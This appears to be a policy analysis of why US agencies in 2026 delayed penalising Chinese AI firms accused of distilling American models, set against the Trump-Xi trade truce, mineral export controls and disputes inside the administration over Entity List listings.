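The 2026 defence act already bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI systems from DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, though the defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. From 2027, a contractor that sells software built on Alibaba's Qwen to the Pentagon may also have to work out whether it is supplying a listed company's product.

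General licences would spare American users, but they would leave the copied abilities in circulation. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security, found that other Chinese labs pick up these abilities from open-weight releases and published methods. If the government sanctioned Moonshot, a rival in Shanghai that had never opened a false account could still download Kimi's weights and train on its answers.

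## How bargaining with China delays enforcement

By early December 2026, US agencies had accused six Chinese firms of distillation but had not publicly penalised any of them for it. They could have tried adding the firms to the Entity List, which requires evidence of risk but not proof that a firm broke the law. But President Donald Trump was negotiating with President Xi Jinping over tariffs, minerals and AI. Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding back listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In November, Trump suggested a similar reason for the slow action against Megaspeed, the cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

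### The truce of autumn 2025

The truce followed a year in which China responded to American trade measures by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. After Trump announced global tariffs in April 2025, China put export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and electronics. It broadened those controls that October, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

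Trump and Xi reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and both governments then suspended some of their restrictions for a year. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to listed firms' subsidiaries, in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

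Suspending the Affiliates Rule makes the Entity List easier to get around. Suppose Z.AI, which is on the list, owned 60 percent of a software company in Singapore. Under the rule, American suppliers would need the same licences to sell to that company as to sell to Z.AI. While the rule is suspended, they can sell the company most ordinary technology without a licence, though separate rules still cover advanced chips.

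Crowell & Moring's account of the exchange includes no American promise to stop blacklisting individual companies. The leaders may have agreed to more in private. When Washington restricted chip rentals in November 2026, China's commerce ministry complained that this violated understandings between the leaders. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* takes "understandings" to mean the truce. Nobody appears to have published the wording of these understandings, so it is unclear whether blacklisting DeepSeek would violate them.

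The two governments have since extended the truce, but only by about two months. The table combines dates from VOA, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

| Suspended measure | Who suspended it | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
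| Higher tariffs | Both governments | 10 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional controls on rare earths | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

China gave up less than it might appear from the table. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, told VOA that China still has its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to US military users.

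### Enforcement and diplomacy month by month

| Date | Enforcement | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | Commerce makes its last Entity List additions for over a year and suspends the Affiliates Rule | Trump and Xi reach the truce in Busan |
| April and May 2026 | Kratsios sends his memo on distillation (23 April) | Trump visits Beijing (May) |
| June 2026 | The Pentagon lists Alibaba (8 June); Reuters reports that the administration is holding back over 100 Entity List additions | The truce continues |
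| July 2026 | Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions and listings | American and Chinese officials discuss distillation in Chengdu |
| September 2026 | Three US agencies name six firms (8 September) | Xi visits Washington; the two sides extend the truce and agree on an AI dialogue |
| October 2026 | The State Department sanctions Zhisuan and MiraclePlus (19 October) | China objects and promises "necessary measures" |
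| November 2026 | Commerce restricts rented chips (16 November) and lists seven firms (23 November) | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; China extends its pauses (9 and 24 November) |

Kratsios's April memo named no company and imposed no penalty, and Trump was due in Beijing about three weeks later. The administration may have limited the memo in this way to protect the visit. But Kratsios runs a science policy office that can't impose sanctions, so he might have written the same memo even if no summit had been planned.

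The Reuters report from June is more direct evidence. According to CNA's account of it, the government had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as national security risks, because the administration was trying not to escalate tensions with Beijing. CNA doesn't say why DeepSeek was flagged. The reasons may have involved chips or military ties, so the report doesn't show that officials were ready to punish copying and then changed their minds.

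At meetings in Chengdu in July, Commerce officials privately warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual-property theft. By 21 July, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly threatened sanctions against Chinese AI developers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). On 23 July, he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that amounted to theft.

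Xi visited Washington in September, two months after that threat. Earlier that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI had publicly named six firms, which suggests the administration was willing to offend him to some extent. But their advisory only described the copying and recommended defences. By then, negotiators were also discussing AI alongside trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive". The summit extended the tariff truce by two months, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

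In November, a scandal and the Republican defeat in the midterm elections strengthened those in Washington who wanted tougher measures. Early that month, news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the spying accusation groundless, and Jensen Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe it.

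Commerce filed its rule on rented chips two days before the Shenzhen summit began. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres that serve Chinese companies, as well as shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A week later, Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five other firms to the Entity List. CNA reports that these were Commerce's first additions to the list since October 2025.

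China did not end the truce in response. On 24 November, the day after the listings, it extended its pause on the ban covering gallium, germanium and antimony. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it had agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that China might have timed the extension as a message to Trump, who had just helped Jensen Huang return to Nvidia. But China had probably planned the extension earlier.

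### Where the truce and the dialogue stood in December

In early December, the truce was still in force and the two governments were negotiating another extension. Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 that month, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 25 November, Washington had announced plans for new tariffs on countries it accuses of having too much manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry, He Yadong, urged a return to "dialogue and consultations" and reserved the right to respond. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that China's overall tariff rate would not exceed the level already agreed, which would make the new tariff much less of a threat to the truce.

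The AI dialogue had produced little that outsiders could check. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Mint did not list distillation among the aims.

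Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement might still influence what each military does, but neither government has published a text it could hold the other to.

### China's position

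Chinese officials reject the idea that distillation is theft in itself, and in Chengdu they defended it as a standard technique of AI development. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) cites a US official who told Reuters that the Chinese side said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This position leaves Beijing free to decide what counts as theft.

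The defence addresses the technique but not the false accounts and stolen payment cards. To answer the complaint about the accounts and cards, Chinese officials would have to argue either that the campaigns never happened or that the firms obtained access honestly. China's commerce ministry has denied the American claims but has not published a detailed rebuttal.

Beijing also encourages distillation at home. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses. Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models. The plan is poor evidence that Beijing ordered the campaigns, because a factory that wants a small, cheap model could follow it by distilling one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

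The US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor among several, including engineering and better algorithms. If Washington is right, its restraint has helped Chinese developers catch up.

On chips, Beijing presents itself as the side that has kept its promises. The commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the November rule, but did not specify any. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said different US agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted. He said China still had many options.

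### What each side can withhold

China's main source of leverage is minerals. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. Manufacturers use gallium in semiconductors and military equipment. In 2025, China's export controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war. Beijing could also cancel aircraft orders, open regulatory investigations of American companies, restrict their access to the Chinese market or stop attending the AI dialogue.

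The United States can withhold chips, market access and tariff relief, restore the Affiliates Rule, or add more firms to the Entity List. It has considerable leverage over chips. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba, which the Pentagon put on its list of Chinese military companies four weeks later. Approval doesn't mean the chips arrived, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China.

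American negotiators can't easily promise Beijing that a firm will be removed from the Entity List, because removal requires a unanimous committee vote. They can promise not to add a firm, which gives them a reason to hold back listings for bargaining even if they think the evidence is good.

### The case for restraint

Listing DeepSeek would add little to the restrictions it already faces, and could do a lot of economic damage if China retaliated by cutting off gallium. An official choosing between a mostly symbolic penalty and steady supplies for American factories could reasonably choose the supplies.

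The argument is less convincing for weapons, because China has kept its ban on exports to US military users throughout the truce. Restraint therefore mainly protects civilian manufacturers, though some of them presumably also make parts that end up in military equipment.

Restraint may also protect the talks on AI risk. If an American or Chinese system caused a serious incident across the border, a working channel between the governments could prevent a much more dangerous misunderstanding. Protecting that channel would be worth a few months' delay in punishing DeepSeek. But it isn't clear that listings would end the talks. A Chinese statement reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing wants the dialogue for its own reasons. Xi also has a political reason to keep relations stable before a Communist Party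 congress in 2027.

Diplomacy might even reduce copying, because a warning from China's industry regulator could affect Moonshot or MiniMax more than an American listing would. Chinese developers have recently asked the regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Their questions suggest that the American complaints have made them nervous, though nobody has reported an answer.

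Other measures have had some effect without an Entity List entry. The labs' own defences have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and one person said the company expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The November chip rule could therefore hurt a suspected distiller far more than an entry aimed at copying would, although it also gave Beijing more reason to complain.

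### The case for acting sooner

Delay lets copiers keep what they have taken, because a government can't remove copied answers from a model that a firm has already trained, or recall weights that the firm has released. By contrast, a government can lower a tariff or resume mineral exports after a deal.

The February accusations don't seem to have deterred the firms, since Anthropic's count for DeepSeek was far higher in July. The lack of penalties may have encouraged them, but newer Claude models may just have been more worth copying, and better detection may explain part of the increase.

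Repeated warnings also become less effective. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that copying saves a developer $20 million and a listing would cost it $100 million. A developer that cares only about money will stop copying if it thinks the chance of a listing is above one in five. Bessent's threat in July may have raised the developer's estimate of that chance. After more than four months without a listing for distillation, the developer has reason to lower its estimate again.

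Beijing may also learn from US restraint that threatening to restrict mineral exports works. The short extensions make this worse because, with deadlines about every two months, any listing will come shortly before or after a negotiation, and someone in Washington can always argue for waiting.

In November, Washington restricted rented chips days before a summit and listed an Alibaba subsidiary days after it. Trump and Xi still met, and China still extended its pause on the minerals ban. The warnings of a trade war that had delayed enforcement seem to have been too pessimistic, at least about the short term. But this was only a partial test, because Washington made seven listings, far fewer than the hundred or more it had held back. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said Beijing was keeping the dispute over AI separate from the truce for now and could still retaliate if Washington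 went further.

Holding off on listing DeepSeek was defensible, because a listing would have done the company little harm. Making a public threat and then not acting is harder to defend, because Bessent's threat annoyed Beijing and let the firms see that no penalty followed. The delay in listing Megaspeed is also harder to defend, because a listing does real damage to a cloud company.

### Other explanations for the delay

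Weak law can explain why prosecutors haven't charged a distiller, and perhaps why the State Department hasn't used its trade-secret sanctions against one. It doesn't explain nearly as well why Commerce hasn't added distillers to the Entity List. Commerce also waited to list Megaspeed, even though that case concerned chip diversion, which export controls are meant to prevent, and so required no new legal theory.

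Secret evidence also doesn't explain the delay well, because officials don't have to publish the evidence behind a listing. The agencies named the six firms in September without revealing their sources. Weak evidence is a more plausible explanation. Megaspeed says Commerce's own inspectors, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all looked and found no sign of illicit chip transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. If that is true, some of the delay may have been ordinary caution. But this is the company's own account, and Commerce listed the company a week and a half after that article without announcing any specific violation.

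Disagreement within the administration explains more of the delay. Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed "for months", but that "Commerce has the pen". Three of those four can sit on the committee that decides on listings, which has at most five members, so on Bessent's account there should have been enough votes. But only Commerce could put the restrictions in place, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

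Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* summarises a more damaging Axios account of the Commerce Secretary. Trump reportedly approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, but Lutnick and his under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler resisted each time. In November, Lutnick warned that tighter restrictions could start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the rest.

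Trump's remarks fit this account only partly. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that on 16 November he said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because otherwise "you could have a blow-up with China". But he also said "I'll make a decision", according to the conservative website Townhall's *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (2026), which is odd if he had already approved the listing three times. He may have approved tougher action in general without deciding on Megaspeed, or Axios's sources may have exaggerated how clear his orders were.

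Bargaining with China still helps explain the delay, because the departments were apparently arguing about how China would react. But if Axios is right, a department that feared Beijing's reaction slowed down measures the President had already approved, and he did not order the delay as part of a negotiating plan. Bessent wanted the listing even though he was preparing the AI dialogue with China, so at least one senior official involved in the talks thought they could continue despite it.

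Everyone in this quarrel also had a reason to shift the blame once the Nvidia scandal broke. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury had written the November chip rule at the direction of the National Security Council. According to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*, Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called this unprecedented and said it might mean the departments had stopped coordinating.

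Industry lobbying may have contributed to the delays, mainly in the cases involving chips. Nvidia gains from sales to China and to customers in Southeast Asia. House Democrats are investigating whether it influenced how Commerce handled Megaspeed, but they have not published evidence that it did. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for the lack of action on distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic want the government to do more. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Washington also dropped proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business earlier in Trump's term. That could reflect lobbying, diplomacy or both.

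A lack of interest or staff may also explain the delay. On 2 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration had disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint unit of the Justice and Commerce departments that fought technology theft. Its report, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, found that spies were targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The newspaper attributed the threat to Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

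Losing the strike force probably matters more for criminal cases than for listings. Prosecutors need investigators to find witnesses and trace files, while the Entity List committee had apparently already received the names of over 100 companies. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which will coordinate cases across the department and recommend which to pursue. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that it is too early to judge the task force's effect. It can't replace the strike force unless the department gives it people to do the same investigative work.

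### How much the dates prove

Trump and Xi met so often in 2026 that an enforcement action or delay close to a meeting is weak evidence that the two are connected. The longest gap between meetings, from May to September, lasted about 19 weeks, so every date from the April memo to early December fell within roughly ten weeks of a meeting.

The thirteen months without a new listing are more informative, because they began around the time of the truce. But CNA says Commerce added no entities at all in that period, so the pause would also have covered Russian and Iranian firms. A wish to avoid offending China doesn't obviously explain a pause that broad, although some companies that supply Russia and Iran operate from China. The same pattern would appear if Commerce had become slow at making listings of any kind.

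Some penalties went ahead during the truce. The Pentagon listed Alibaba in June, less than a month after Trump's visit to Beijing, and the State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus in October, between two summits. Neither action needed Commerce's approval. They are easier to explain if the obstacle was mostly at Commerce than if the White House had ordered a halt to everything that might annoy Beijing. They would also make sense if both governments understood the truce to cover export controls in particular.

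The best evidence that diplomacy caused delay is what officials said, especially Trump's remark on Megaspeed and the Reuters report on the held-back listings. Trump was talking about chips and said only that Lutnick "might" have delayed. No official appears to have said publicly that the administration spared DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other firm a penalty for distillation to protect the truce.

The end of the truce would be a better test. If it lapsed in January and Commerce quickly listed the firms it had delayed listing, the truce would probably have been the main obstacle. If Commerce still did nothing, weak evidence or its own reluctance would be a better explanation.
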